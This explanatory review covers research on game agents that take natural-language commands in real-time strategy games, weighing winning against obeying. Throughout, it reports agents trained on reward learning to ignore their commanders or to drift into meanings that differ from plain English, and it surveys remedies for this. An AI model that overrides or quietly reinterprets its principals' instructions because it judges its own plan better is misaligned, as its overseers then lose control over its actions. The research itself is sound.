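# Agents that take natural-language commands in real-time strategy games: the trade-off between winning and obeying

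## What do winning and obeying mean for a game-playing agent?

Real-time strategy games are video games in which each player runs an economy and an army without taking turns. Artificial intelligence researchers use these games for testing, and some have trained agents that play while a commander (a person, a script or another model) gives them commands such as "attack" or "build an archer". The agent is supposed to win and to obey the commander, but sometimes it cannot do both.

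*Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Wang and Wu, 2022) illustrates the conflict between winning and obeying with an example from a small game called MiniRTS. Very few enemy units remain, and an attack would win the game, but the commander says "retreat". Xu and colleagues suggest that a person might give this command out of bias or because part of the map is hidden, and they think an obedient agent should retreat anyway. In the collection of human games that accompanies MiniRTS, "Retreat." is the fourth most frequent command, with 323 uses, and "Attack." is the most frequent, with 527, according to *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* (Hu, Gong and colleagues, 2019).

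### The games: StarCraft II, MiniRTS and MicroRTS

In a standard match of StarCraft II, two players start on a map with deposits of minerals and gas. A player gathers these resources, spends them on buildings that produce units, assembles an army, and wins by destroying all the opponent's buildings. A game lasts from a few minutes to an hour (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017, *StarCraft II*). Players normally see only the parts of the map where they have units and must send scouts to explore the rest, which is hidden by the "fog of war". An early choice of building can decide a battle thousands of steps later.

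A program has too many possible actions to check them all, though estimates of the number vary with what counts as a single choice. Vinyals and colleagues count about 10^8 possible actions at each moment for a program that uses a human player's point-and-click interface. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gives about 10^26 for AlphaStar, the DeepMind agent that later reached StarCraft II's top human league, because one of its actions could address any subset of its units. *Comparing Observation and Action Representations for Deep Reinforcement Learning in μRTS* (2019) cites 10^50 or more for StarCraft and adds that real-time strategy games typically run at 10 to 50 decision cycles per second. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, puts the number of possible game states at around 10^1685 and rules out exact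 planning for that reason.

StarCraft II is also expensive to train on. *Gym-μRTS* (Huang, Ontañón and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaStar's training took 3,072 cores of specialised machine-learning chips and 50,400 ordinary processor cores for 44 days. Researchers still use the game, but often only part of it. *JEV-Star* (2026), for example, pairs a fast controller with a language model that writes guidance for single battles, one of them with 22 units on each side. Most research groups cannot afford to train an agent on the full game at AlphaStar's scale, so researchers also use smaller games.

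MiniRTS is a simplified real-time strategy game. In the version that Hu and colleagues built, each game takes place on a new, randomly generated map of 32 by 32 cells. Every unit can cross grass, but only dragons, which fly, can cross water. The game has six types of building and seven types of unit. Peasants mine and build. Spearmen are effective against cavalry, cavalry against swordmen, and swordmen against spearmen. Only archers and guard towers can hit a dragon, and catapults demolish buildings. Fog of war hides whatever the player has not scouted. A player wins by killing all the enemy units or destroying the enemy base. Because units have counters, a simple command like "build an archer" can be excellent against one opponent and nearly useless against another.

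Hu and colleagues made this version to study language. They had people play in pairs against scripted opponents. One person, the commander, typed commands but could not move the units. The other, the executor, moved the units and had the task of carrying out the commands, not winning the game. The recorded games therefore show what people do when they obey, including when the command is bad.

MicroRTS, also written μRTS, is simpler still. Workers gather resources and put up two kinds of building: a base, which produces more workers, and a barracks, which produces light, ranged and heavy fighters. Light units are fast and take few resources to produce. Ranged units strike from a distance but die easily. Heavy units are slow, take many resources to produce, and are hard for light ones to hurt. The game is attractive because training an agent takes little computing power. Huang and colleagues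 trained one for a map of 16 by 16 cells in about 60 hours on one machine with a single graphics processor, and on that map it could defeat every past competition bot they tested. MicroRTS can hide information from players, but Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) tested their agent with the whole map visible in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*. Their agent receives fixed symbols such as HEAVY or DEFENSE instead of sentences. Their findings come from a game with four kinds of mobile unit and no need to scout, so they may not carry over to StarCraft II.

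### How an agent learns to play

An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to its next action. In the learning agents discussed here, the rule is a neural network that outputs π(a | o), the probability of each action a given observation o. A command-conditioned policy also takes the current command c as input and is written π(a | o, c). In the agent that Xu and colleagues trained, the command can also be blank, written NA. With NA at every step, the policy works like an ordinary game-playing agent's. This no-command condition is the baseline for judging obedience because it shows what the agent does on its own.

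Behaviour cloning trains the network on recorded human games, adjusting its parameters so that the action the human took in each situation becomes more probable. This lowers the negative log-likelihood, which is −log π(a | o, c) averaged over the recorded actions, so a lower score means closer imitation. An action's term in that average is 0.69 if the policy gives the action a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 if the probability is 0.05.

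*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that the method assumes the expert acts optimally. The people who played MiniRTS did not, so an agent that copied them perfectly would be a mediocre player. Hu and colleagues report that the human pairs won 58.6% of their games. Xu and colleagues, who reprocessed the data because the original script was not public, report 47.2% and note that the opponents were much weaker than the game's default opponent.

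In reinforcement learning, the agent plays and collects reward, and the training program makes the actions that led to more reward more probable. The aim is to maximise the expected sum of γ^t · r_t over a game, where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes early reward count for more than late reward. In MiniRTS the reward is 1 at the end of a won game and 0 at every other step, so the agent has to learn from a single number which of its many actions helped.

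Designers often add smaller rewards during the game. Huang and colleagues give their MicroRTS agent 10 points for a win and −10 for a loss, plus 1 point for each resource it harvests and 4 for each combat unit it produces. They concede that an agent can earn more from harvesting and production than from winning. Neither kind of reward includes a term for doing what a commander asks. For this reason, Xu and colleagues combine reinforcement learning with behaviour cloning from human games, their only source of information about what obedience looks like.

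The usual measure of success is the win rate, the share of games an agent wins against stated opponents. The opponents have to be stated because the win rate depends heavily on them. The main agent of Leenders and colleagues won all 100 of its games against coacAI, a scripted bot that won the MicroRTS competition in 2020, but about a third of its games against RAISocketAI, the 2023 winner.

The win rate also depends on how draws are counted. Leenders and colleagues exclude them and divide wins by wins plus losses. Hu and colleagues report draws separately. Their best model won 57.9% of its games, lost 30.5% and drew the rest, which would be a win rate of 65.5% if draws were excluded. Chance affects the measured rate too. If an agent's true win rate is 60%, its measured rate will usually be within about ten percentage points of that over 100 games, and within about three over 1,200 games,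 the number that Xu and colleagues play in simulation.

### Competence and compliance

Competence is how well the agent plays, measured by its win rate against specified opponents. Compliance is doing what a command asks because the commander gave it, so a different command would have produced different behaviour.

The second half of that definition excludes coincidence. If an agent already has its army at home when the commander says "defend" and leaves it there, an observer who checks only the army's position will record a success. The DEFENSE command of Leenders and colleagues, for example, describes what their agent does anyway when it plays for the game reward. They therefore check separately whether the agent met a command's criterion and whether giving the command changed its behaviour, since only a change is evidence of compliance.

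A study can measure both winning and obeying. *Adaptive Command* (2025), on StarCraft II, reports a win rate and a rating from 1 to 5 of how accurately the system carried out the player's commands, though the research team gave the ratings themselves.

Most commands also leave room for skill. Xu and colleagues describe a human executor who, when told to "attack", goes for an enemy unit at full health while another is close to death. Finishing off the weak unit would have obeyed the command just as well and been better play. Similarly, a retreat can save an army or lose half of it on the way. A competent agent can therefore carry out a mediocre command well enough to win.

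Obeying a command lowers the agent's chance of winning only when the command, as the agent carries it out, is worse than the agent's own choice. Let v_own be the agent's chance of winning from the current position if it follows its own choice, and v_command its chance if it does what the commander asks. Obeying reduces the chance of winning by v_own − v_command. This difference is positive in the "retreat" case. It is zero if the commander asks for what the agent was about to do, and then nobody can tell from that game whether the command had any effect. It is negative if the commander has the better idea, and an agent that ignores the command then loses games it could have won.

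Whether obeying a command helps or hurts the agent's chances of winning can depend on the opponent. Leenders and colleagues froze their agent, let each game run to a suitable point and then issued one of several sets of commands. With a command to build light units, the agent won all 8 games against coacAI and all 7 against obiBotKenobi, another competition bot. With a command to build ranged units, it again won all 8 games against coacAI, but only 1 of 8 against obiBotKenobi. With a command to build heavy units, it lost all 8 games against coacAI. Eight games is a small sample, but luck is a poor explanation for a change from 8 wins to 8 losses, and the coacAI games were identical until the command.

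### A toy example

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent wins 60 games in 100 when it makes its own decisions. A poor commander has a plan that wins 20 games in 100 when the agent carries it out, and a good commander has one that wins 90. At the start of each game the agent decides once, with probability q, to obey for the whole game. Its expected number of wins in 100 games is

W(q) = (1 − q) × 60 + q × w,

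where w is 20 with the poor commander and 90 with the good one.

| | q = 0 (never obeys) | q = 0.5 | q = 1 (always obeys) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor commander, w = 20 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Good commander, w = 90 | 60 | 75 | 90 |

Raising q by 0.1 reduces wins by four in 100 games with the poor commander and increases them by three with the good one. An agent that never obeys misses the help of a good commander while avoiding the harm of a poor one. If it cannot tell which kind it has, its best policy depends on how common each kind is. With a share p of good commanders, full obedience wins 90p + 20(1 − p) games in 100, which exceeds the 60 won by never obeying only when p is above 4/7, or about 57%.

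The gap between the two rows of the table is 70q. It is zero for an agent that ignores its commander and grows as the agent obeys more often, so losing many games under a poor commander can be a sign that the agent is obeying. Xu and colleagues use this kind of check, with scripted commanders that ask for the best or the worst units to build.

Real games are more complicated. A commander in MiniRTS gives about 14 commands per game, and an agent may follow "build a stable" but ignore "retreat" a few minutes later. Following half of one plan and then half of another may work worse than following either plan throughout, in which case the win rate would not change linearly between the two ends of the table. Teaching an agent to obey may also change how well it plays without commands, so the figure of 60 may change too.

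The toy example assumes its win rates and its value of q. With a real agent, researchers have to train it to obey and still play well. They have to measure how many wins the agent loses by obeying commanders who are neither hopeless nor perfect. They also need a way to tell whether the command caused the agent's behavior when it appears to obey.

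## How do agents learn to act on typed commands?

An untrained network has no connection between the word "retreat" and moving units away from the enemy, so training has to create one. In 2019, Hu and colleagues did this by training a MiniRTS executor to copy people carrying out commands. The same year, a team at the US Army Research Laboratory gave a StarCraft II agent extra reward for reaching the situation a command described.

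*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) reviews agents that follow commands and agents that derive rewards from them, and cites command-following systems from as early as 2004. Most of the work it reviews used sentences generated from templates, and the tasks were often as simple as "Go to the red hat". Reaching the hat completes that task, but an agent in a strategy game can do exactly what its commander asks and still lose.

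### Recording people who carry out commands

In the games that Hu and colleagues recorded, both players on a team saw the same parts of the map. The commander could type anything, pause the game to think, and warn the executor if they did not follow a command precisely. The executor could ask for clarification or a new command.

Hu and colleagues also checked that executors carried out the commands. New players first worked as executors for a scripted commander while a program compared their actions with the commands. After "build a barrack", for example, the program checked whether the player started building one. Players who didn't qualify within five games could not take part. The researchers then tracked how well each executor carried out commands and how many warnings the commanders gave, and used this information to decide whom to exclude. The recordings are therefore good evidence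 of how people carry out simple commands, but they may be weaker evidence for commands like "retreat", which are harder for a program to check.

The dataset contains 5,392 games and 76,045 commands. An average game lasts 16 minutes, and each command corresponds to about seven actions.

The commands are hard to learn from because they vary so much. There are 50,669 different ones, so an agent cannot learn most of them through repetition. Some require counting ("Send all but 1 peasant to mine") and some set a condition ("If attacked retreat south"). Others, such as "Make 2 more cavalry and send them over with the other ones," make sense only together with an earlier command.

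### From a sentence to a unit's action

The executor that Hu and colleagues built is a command-conditioned policy. It chooses an action for every unit the player owns, in several steps.

The first step turns the command into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the most successful version, a recurrent network processes the words one at a time and updates the vector after each word. The result depends on word order, so "attack the dragon with the archer" and "attack the archer with the dragon" get different vectors. Other parts of the network represent the map and the condition of the units, using one vector for each friendly unit, enemy unit, resource deposit and map cell.

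Next, the network combines the last five commands, because an old command can still be in force. A peasant who is out scouting after "keep scouting" should carry on when the commander types "build 3 peasants". The network therefore weights the five commands separately for each unit, a technique called attention. If u is the unit's vector and c_1 to c_5 are the vectors of the commands, which also encode how old each command is, the weight of command i in the usual form of this technique is

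w_i = exp(u · c_i) / [exp(u · c_1) + … + exp(u · c_5)].

The product u · c_i is a number that is high when the two vectors are similar. Suppose it is 2 for "keep scouting" and 0 for the other four commands. Then "keep scouting" gets a weight of 0.65 and each of the others gets 0.09. The network multiplies each of the five command vectors by its weight and adds the results, and the sum is that unit's summary of what the commander wants.

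The network then estimates whether all the units should continue what they are doing. If not, it picks one of seven types of action for each unit: idle, continue, gather, attack, train a unit, construct a building, or move.

The network chooses the target last. For an attack, the candidates are the visible enemies. For a move, they are the cells of the map, and for training, they are the types of unit. The network compares the unit's vector and command summary with each candidate's vector, converts the results into probabilities and samples one candidate from them. After "build an archer", a well-trained executor would give the workshop the action "train a unit" with the target "archer" and leave the peasants mining.

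Hu and colleagues trained all these parts by behaviour cloning. For each recorded moment, training lowers the loss

L = −log P(k) − (1 − k) × Σ log P(a_u),

where k is 1 if the person left all the units to continue and 0 otherwise, a_u is the action the person gave to unit u, and the sum runs over all the units. Since the loss covers every unit at once, an average of about 3 does not mean that the network gave each single action a probability of 5%. Hu and colleagues also deleted the moments between a new command and the person's first response to it, so that the executor would react promptly.

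### How much the commands helped

To measure the value of language, Hu and colleagues compared four executors. The first received no commands. The second received a separate code for each sentence, except that all rare sentences shared a single "unknown" code. The third received a bag of words, which is the sum of the word vectors and ignores word order. The fourth used the recurrent network. Each played against the first.

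| How the executor receives commands | Negative log-likelihood | Won | Lost | Drew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commands | 3.15 | 41.2% | 40.7% | 18.1% |
| One code per sentence | 3.05 | 49.6% | 37.9% | 12.5% |
| Bag of words | 2.89 | 54.2% | 33.9% | 11.9% |
| Recurrent network | 2.88 | 57.9% | 30.5% | 11.7% |

The negative log-likelihood fell by 0.27 from the top row to the bottom, so the best executor gave the recorded human actions about 1.3 times as much probability on average. More than half of this improvement, 0.16, came from replacing sentence codes with words. An executor that reads words can use what it has learned about "dragon" in a sentence it has never seen. Using word order accounted for only 0.01 of the improvement.

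Earlier commands helped the executor more than word order did. When Hu and colleagues gave the recurrent executor only the current command, its negative log-likelihood rose to 2.93 and its wins fell to 52.9%, both slightly worse than for the bag-of-words executor given five commands. Hu and colleagues give no margins of error for the win rates, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

A second network, not a person, issued the commands in these test games. Hu and colleagues had trained it on the choices of the human commanders, and it selected from the 500 commands that people had used most often. The same pair of networks won more often when it had more commands to choose from, with 47.8% of games won with 50 commands and 55.4% with 250.

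This setup shows that an agent can play better by first choosing a plan in words and then acting on it, but not that the executor would obey a new person's commands. The commander network issued the kind of command that people had given in similar positions, and the executor had learned from those same positions. An executor could do well under such a commander and still ignore a "retreat" command given when it was winning. Researchers could detect this by giving the executor unsuitable commands, or different commands in the same position, but Hu and colleagues report neither test.

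Some of the gain in wins may come from a simple form of memory rather than from language. The commander network also received a running average of the enemy units seen so far. Hu and colleagues describe this input only for the commander, so the two networks together may have had more information about the opponent than the executor alone.

Hu and colleagues also watched their agent play and judged that it carried out most commands as a person plausibly would. It often got the number right in commands such as "build 3 dragons", but it sometimes acted without any command. They attribute this partly to human executors who had done the same, and partly to the agent's failure to learn how actions depend on commands.

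### Rewarding an agent for completing a command

Extra rewards for intermediate steps help an agent learn, but adding them requires access to the agent's code and knowledge of how it works. The Army team wanted people without this access or knowledge to be able to guide the agent by typing the steps.

For this, a program has to recognise when the agent has completed a step. Waytowich, Barton and colleagues (2019), in *Grounding Natural Language Commands to StarCraft II Game States*, trained a network to match commands with game states. One part of the network turns a command into a vector of 256 numbers, and another part turns two successive frames of the game into a vector of the same length. If d is the distance between the two vectors, training minimises the average of

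(d − y)²,

plus a penalty on large network parameters. Here y is 0 if the state fulfils the command and 1 if it does not. Training thus pulls matching pairs together and keeps other pairs about one unit apart. After training, a distance below 0.5 counts as a match.

The network learned five commands: "select a worker unit", "build a supply depot", "build the marine barracks", "click on the barracks" and "train a marine unit". Its examples came from an agent taking random actions, and handwritten rules labelled them. For "build a supply depot", the rule counted the supply depot pixels on the screen and recorded a success whenever the count rose.

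The network was right on 80.4% of the examples held out of training. Only a third of the 150,000 examples were matches, so if the held-out examples had the same mix, a network that always answered "no match" would still have been right about 67% of the time.

*A Narration-based Reward Shaping Approach using Grounded Natural Language Commands* (Waytowich, Barton and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team then used the network to train an agent. They chose BuildMarines, a small StarCraft II task in which the agent has to produce as many marines (basic soldiers) as possible in a limited time. The agent must first build supply depots and a barracks, but the game rewards it only for marines. The researchers limited the agent to the actions the task needs.

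The agent works through a list of commands in a fixed order. At each step, the matching network computes the distance between the current game state and the current command. If the distance is below a threshold, the agent receives a bonus on top of the game's reward and moves on to the next command. The agent also takes the command and state vectors as input, so its policy can depend on the command.

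After 90 million steps of training, this agent built more than 30 marines per game on average, compared with about five for an agent trained only on the game's own reward. Waytowich and colleagues also trained a third agent, which received its bonuses directly from the handwritten rules. It learned faster at first, reaching 30 to 35 marines within about 10 million steps, but the agent with typed commands overtook it after about 70 million. That late lead is weak evidence that language helped, because the third agent did not receive the extra input vectors.

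In another test, the researchers reworded all five commands, for example to "construct a supply depot" and "prepare a marine unit", and trained a new agent without retraining the matching network. This agent averaged about 25 to 30 marines, so the matching network can handle some unfamiliar wording. However, the researchers chose the new phrases themselves and changed only a word or two in each.

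Typed commands did not save any programming in this experiment, because someone had to write a rule for each command to label the training examples. Those rules worked almost as well when used directly to give the bonuses. Waytowich and colleagues acknowledge that such rules cannot always be written, and suggest that people could describe recorded matches instead.

The experiment is also weak evidence of compliance. All five commands were steps towards more marines, and they always came in a sensible order, so the agent could have learned the routine while ignoring the sentences. Nobody told it to stop building marines or to do anything that would lower its score. Leenders and colleagues later also used handwritten success criteria, but with commands that require conflicting things, such as different armies.

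### Copying people's mistakes

A rule that detects a new supply depot is easy to write, but a rule for "retreat" or "If attacked retreat south" is much harder. The main advantage of imitation is that human games provide examples of such commands without any rules, but the executor also learns the mistakes of the people it copies.

Training even penalises the executor for avoiding these mistakes. When a person responds to "attack" by hitting an enemy at full health instead of one that is nearly dead, an executor that prefers the nearly dead enemy gives less probability to the person's choice. Its negative log-likelihood is therefore higher, which counts as worse.

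*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) tested Hu and colleagues' imitation-trained commander and executor against a set of scripted opponents. The pair won 30.3% of its games, while human pairs won 58.6% against similar but not identical opponents. One likely reason is that small errors lead an agent into positions that the human games do not cover.

Jacob and colleagues then took both networks, which had learned by copying people, and trained them further with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the result of the game. The pair's win rate rose to 65.7%, and to 86.9% with three times as much training. But the reward did not depend on what the commands meant, and the executor began to respond to some of them in ways that no longer matched their ordinary meaning, a change called semantic drift.

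## Why does training to win teach an agent to ignore commands?

An executor that has learned to obey commands from human games can stop obeying them when it is trained to win. It may ignore the commands if they contain no useful information about the game. If they do contain useful information, the executor has a reason to keep using them, but it need not interpret them according to their ordinary meaning.

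### When commands carry no information

Let Q(o, a) be the agent's chance of winning if it takes action a after observing o and plays as well as possible from then on. Here o covers everything the agent has seen in the game so far. Suppose the reward depends only on the game, and the command c tells the agent nothing about the game that o does not already contain. Then

Q(o, c, a) = Q(o, a) for every command c,

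and the action with the highest value is the same under every command. An agent that always takes this action plays optimally and ignores its commander.

Suppose that when very few enemy units remain in MiniRTS, attacking wins 90% of games and retreating wins 60%, whatever the commander types. With these invented numbers, if the commander types "attack" half the time and "retreat" half the time, an obedient agent wins 75% of games and an agent that always attacks wins 90%. Reinforcement learning therefore teaches the agent to attack even when the commander types "retreat".

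The argument shows only that some optimal policy ignores commands. If two units are equally good against an opponent, an agent can let the commander choose between them without hurting its chances of winning. Its obedience may then survive training, even though the reward doesn't encourage it. Training can also stop well before the agent reaches an optimal policy. Still, Xu and colleagues report that training with random commands made their agent inclined to ignore commands.

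A reward for compliance would make the value of an action depend on the command. But Leenders and colleagues point out that in a game against an opponent, such a bonus trades off directly against winning.

Commands in MiniRTS may still carry useful information. They could not reveal a hidden enemy, because the human commander and executor saw the same parts of the map. But the equation assumes that the agent already makes the best possible use of what it sees. A real network doesn't, so a commander with a better plan can help it win.

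### When the pair invents its own code

Suppose that commands are useful and that a commander network and an executor train together. The commander has learned to issue "build a spearman" against cavalry and "build a swordman" against spearmen, and the executor builds the unit named. If the commander swaps the two commands and the executor swaps its responses, the pair still builds the same units in the same situations and wins as many games as before.

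The reward therefore favours a consistent code, which need not be ordinary English. A person who takes over as commander and types "build a spearman" will get a swordman. This executor responds to commands, since a different command would have produced a different unit, but it doesn't follow their English meaning.

Jacob and colleagues studied how a commander and an executor end up with one code or the other in a signalling game, a simple model of communication that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. The commander sees a triangle or a square, each half the time, and sends the message "push red" or "push blue". The executor sees only the message and pushes a button. Both receive a reward of 1 if the executor pushes red for a triangle or blue for a square, and 0 otherwise.

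Each agent has a single adjustable number. The commander sends the right message with probability x, and the executor pushes the button named in the message with probability y. The pair succeeds if both get it right or both get it wrong, so its chance of success is

J = xy + (1 − x)(1 − y).

Training moves each number in the direction that raises J. This changes x in proportion to y − ½, and y in proportion to x − ½, so the sum x + y moves away from 1 while the gap between x and y shrinks. If the sum starts above 1, both numbers end at 1 and the messages keep their ordinary meaning. If it starts below 1, both end at 0. The commander then always names the wrong button, the executor always pushes the one the commander did not name, and the pair succeeds every time.

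Suppose the executor has learned from people to push the named button 70% of the time, but the commander sends the right message only 20% of the time. These probabilities sum to 0.9, and training proceeds as follows, with time in arbitrary units.

| Training time | Commander sends the right message (x) | Executor pushes the named button (y) | Pair succeeds (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 70% | 38% |
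| 1 | 27% | 46% | 52% |
| 2 | 10% | 16% | 77% |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The success rate rises throughout, so someone watching only that number would see nothing wrong. If the commander starts at 40% instead of 20%, the sum is 1.1 and the pair settles on the ordinary meanings.

### Why a second task can help

Jacob and colleagues then added a second task with the opposite rewards, blue for a triangle and red for a square. The two tasks have separate commanders but share an executor. Jacob and colleagues proved that the messages keep their ordinary meaning if the two commanders start identical and the executor starts with y above ½.

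In the example, both commanders now start by saying "push red" for a triangle 20% of the time. This makes the first commander wrong 80% of the time, but the second is right 80% of the time because a triangle calls for blue in its task. The two tasks' effects on the executor cancel out at first, so y stays at 70%. But each commander earns more reward by using the words as the executor already understands them. As the first becomes wrong less often and the second right more often, the effects no longer cancel out, and y rises to 100%.

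The result depends heavily on the identical start. If both commanders begin by sending the wrong message for their own task 80% of the time, the same equations lead to drift despite the second task. The proof also assumes exact, infinitely small training steps. Each agent is described by only one number, so the executor cannot learn to push red regardless of the message, and the model therefore excludes agents that ignore commands. Jacob and colleagues leave more complex agents to future work.

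### Semantic drift in MiniRTS

Jacob and colleagues tested the idea on a real game by further training the imitation-trained pair from Hu and colleagues, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or draw. The commander still chose from a fixed list of human commands, so the wording stayed normal and only the meaning could drift.

In joint training, one commander and one executor played under the original rules. In multitask training, one executor played under three sets of rules, with a separate commander for each. The rules differed in how effective each type of unit was against the others. For example, cavalry attacked swordmen at 1.5 times normal strength under the original rules, but at half strength under one of the alternatives. The agents played 15,000 games under each set of rules they trained on, so the multitask executor played 45,000 games in total.

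Jacob and colleagues measured drift by giving both executors randomly chosen commands. They kept the cases in which the command asked for a unit by name, as in "build an archer", and the executor trained a unit of any type. For each type named, they calculated the probability that the executor trained a different type, then added these probabilities together. The total was 2.98 after joint training and 1.98 after multitask training.

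For each named unit, the probabilities add up to 1, so the highest possible total is the number of units named. If the table covers all seven unit types in MiniRTS, the executor trained the wrong type 43% of the time on average after joint training and 28% after multitask training. Multitask training thus removed about a third of the mismatches.

Some of the remaining 1.98 may not be drift. An executor that copies people also makes mistakes, and Jacob and colleagues give no total for the executor before reinforcement learning. The state of the game may also prevent a match. Xu and colleagues explain that a workshop can produce archers, dragons and catapults, while each of the other unit-producing buildings makes only one type. A player who has a stable but no workshop cannot train an archer right away, and if the executor trains cavalry in the meantime, that counts as a mismatch in the table.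 On the other hand, the total leaves out every case where the executor trained nothing, and it doesn't cover commands such as "attack" or "retreat".

Some words drifted more than others. After joint training, "swordman" shifted towards meaning spearmen, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to spearmen being slightly stronger overall. An executor that read "swordman" as "spearman" won more often, so training reinforced the mistake. Drift of this kind is systematic, since the executor gains by building something better than what the commander asked for.

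### Did multitask training cost wins?

Jacob and colleagues also measured win rates under the original rules, over 2,000 games for each pairing. They tested each executor with the commander it had trained with and with the imitation-trained commander, which uses words more like people do.

| Training of the executor | Games in training | Wins with its own commander | Wins with the imitation-trained commander |
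|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 15,000 | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Joint | 45,000 | 86.9% | 59.2% |
| Multitask | 45,000 | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| Multitask | 135,000 | 90.6% | 67.2% |

Multitask training led to more wins than joint training after the same number of games under the original rules, but the multitask executor had also played 30,000 games under other rules. When both had played 45,000 games in total, the jointly trained pair won more often. In the same comparison under three other sets of rules, joint training led to more wins in two cases and multitask training in one. Multitask training is therefore a reasonable choice if games under other rules are easy to run, but someone with a fixed number of games who cares only about winning would often do better with joint training.

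Jacob and colleagues interpret the last column as further evidence of less drift, because an executor that has kept the ordinary meanings should work better with an unfamiliar commander. This evidence is weaker than the table of units. After the shorter training, the jointly trained executor lost 17 percentage points when the commander changed, and the multitask executor lost 16. After the longer training, they lost 28 and 23 points respectively. Part of each loss must come from the imitation-trained commander choosing worse plans, and the multitask executor may simply be the better player.

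A further test shows that these executors had not learned to ignore commands. Under rules it had never played, the multitask executor won 88.3% of its games with a commander trained for those rules, but only 33.2% with a commander that chose at random. The executor had good reason to depend on its commanders during training, because each commander specialised in one set of rules and its commands could help the executor work out which units were worth building.

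### Seeded iterated learning

Researchers had already tried to prevent drift by alternating reward-driven training with imitation. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, worked with a sender, which writes messages, and a receiver, which acts on them. Both first learn from human examples. The method then repeats a loop:

1. Copy both agents. The copies, called teachers, train together for a while to do the task better.
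2. The teacher sender writes messages for many situations, and the original sender, called the student, trains briefly to imitate them.
3. The student receiver trains to do the task with the student sender's new messages.

The imitation step is short so that the student cannot memorise everything the teacher writes. The student tends to learn the regular patterns and miss the oddities the teacher has developed. Lu and colleagues checked this with a separate language model, which in most rounds assigned higher probability to the student's sentences than to the teacher's.

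Lu and colleagues tested seeded iterated learning on a translation game. The sender translates French into English, the receiver translates that English into German, and only the German counts towards the task. They scored the translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a translation matches a human one. Ordinary training raised the German score by 11.3 points but lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its original level.

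When Lu and colleagues stopped the loop partway and continued with ordinary training, the English score began to fall sharply while the German score kept rising. We would expect this if the reward doesn't depend on the code the agents use. The loop doesn't prevent drift permanently, so it has to run for as long as the agents train on the task.

A simpler remedy is to train on the human examples and the task together, with a weight that sets how much the examples count. Lu and colleagues found that the English still drifted when the weight was low. A high weight left the English score 1.2 points above that of seeded iterated learning, but the German score 3.6 points below. Designers who use this remedy have to choose between doing the task well and keeping the language intact.

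Sentences can also stay fluent while their meaning changes. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) reports that rewarding agents for probable English reduced drift somewhat but did not preserve meaning, and that tying the words to images worked better. Lu and colleagues therefore also tested whether a program could pick the right picture from the sender's English description. The program's accuracy stayed constant under seeded iterated learning, so the sentences became more fluent without losing their meaning.

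Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found weaknesses in both remedies in a follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*. Joint training on the task and human examples worked at first, but the English score collapsed after about 150,000 steps. Around the same time, the two goals began to push the network's parameters in opposite directions. Seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse, but its sender assigned lower probability to real human translations. Lu and colleagues combined the methods by training the teacher on human examples as well as the task. The combination avoided the collapse and had the highest English score, though it still modelled human translations less well than joint training.

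These experiments preserve the language of the agent that writes the messages. In a strategy game with a human commander, the executor must keep responding to messages according to their meaning, but the receiver in the translation game was trained only for the task. Xu and colleagues describe the combined method as the one most closely related to their own, but object that it treats human behavior as perfect, which it is not in MiniRTS.

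## How can one agent be trained both to win and to obey?

Copying people teaches an agent to respond to commands but leaves it a mediocre player, and training it to win can make it stop obeying. Xu and colleagues combined the two kinds of training in a method called REinforced demonstration Distillation (RED), presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2022. In October 2026, Leenders and colleagues still described RED as closely related to their own approach.

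### Winning within a limit

RED's objective is to win as often as possible without departing too far from what people did under the same commands. In symbols, training should find the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[Σ r_t], where each action a_t comes from π(a | o_t, NA),

subject to

L(π) = E_D[−log π(a | o, c)] ≤ δ.

J is the expected total reward over a game, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. D is the collection of human games, and L is the negative log-likelihood of the actions recorded in D, given the commands that people typed. δ is the limit.

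The objective does not measure whether the agent carried out a command. Xu and colleagues use L as a stand-in because obedience to a command like "defend" is hard to measure automatically. The people in the recorded games were trying to obey, so their actions after "defend" show what obeying it looks like. A policy that gives those actions high probability should therefore tend to obey too.

The limit is above zero because L would be zero only if the policy gave every recorded action, including the mistakes, a probability of 1. Xu and colleagues allow L, measured on human games held out of training, to be up to 10% higher than for a policy trained only by behaviour cloning. RED's L was 3.13, so if it met the limit, the cloned policy's L was at least 2.85. Ten percent of 2.85 is about 0.28, so the policy can give the recorded actions about a quarter less probability on average than the cloned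 policy does.

The policy can use more of this allowance on some actions than on others. Suppose the cloned policy gives a 60% probability to the human mistake of attacking a healthy enemy instead of a dying one. If training lowers this to 40% in favour of attacking the dying enemy, the action's term in L rises from 0.51 to 0.92. Even if this happened to half of all recorded actions and the rest stayed the same, L would rise by only 0.20.

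A 10% limit may be too loose to guarantee obedience. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, the executor that received no commands scored only about 9% worse than the best one that did, so it would have met a 10% limit. The comparison is rough because the two studies processed the data and defined actions differently, but it suggests that an executor can predict much of what people do from the position alone.

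L is also an average over all commands, so a policy that copies people closely when they mine could keep L low and still do badly on "retreat". Leenders and colleagues avoid this by setting a separate success rate for each command.

Xu and colleagues call the stand-in "a very misleading signal" because a lower L did not always mean that the policy predicted more human actions correctly. They also tried to learn a measure of obedience from the human games, but it worked poorly. They suspect that the games were too few and too badly played.

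### Why the command is blank

Surprisingly, the objective J has NA in place of a command, so the agent never receives a command during reinforcement learning, even though it should be able to win when given one.

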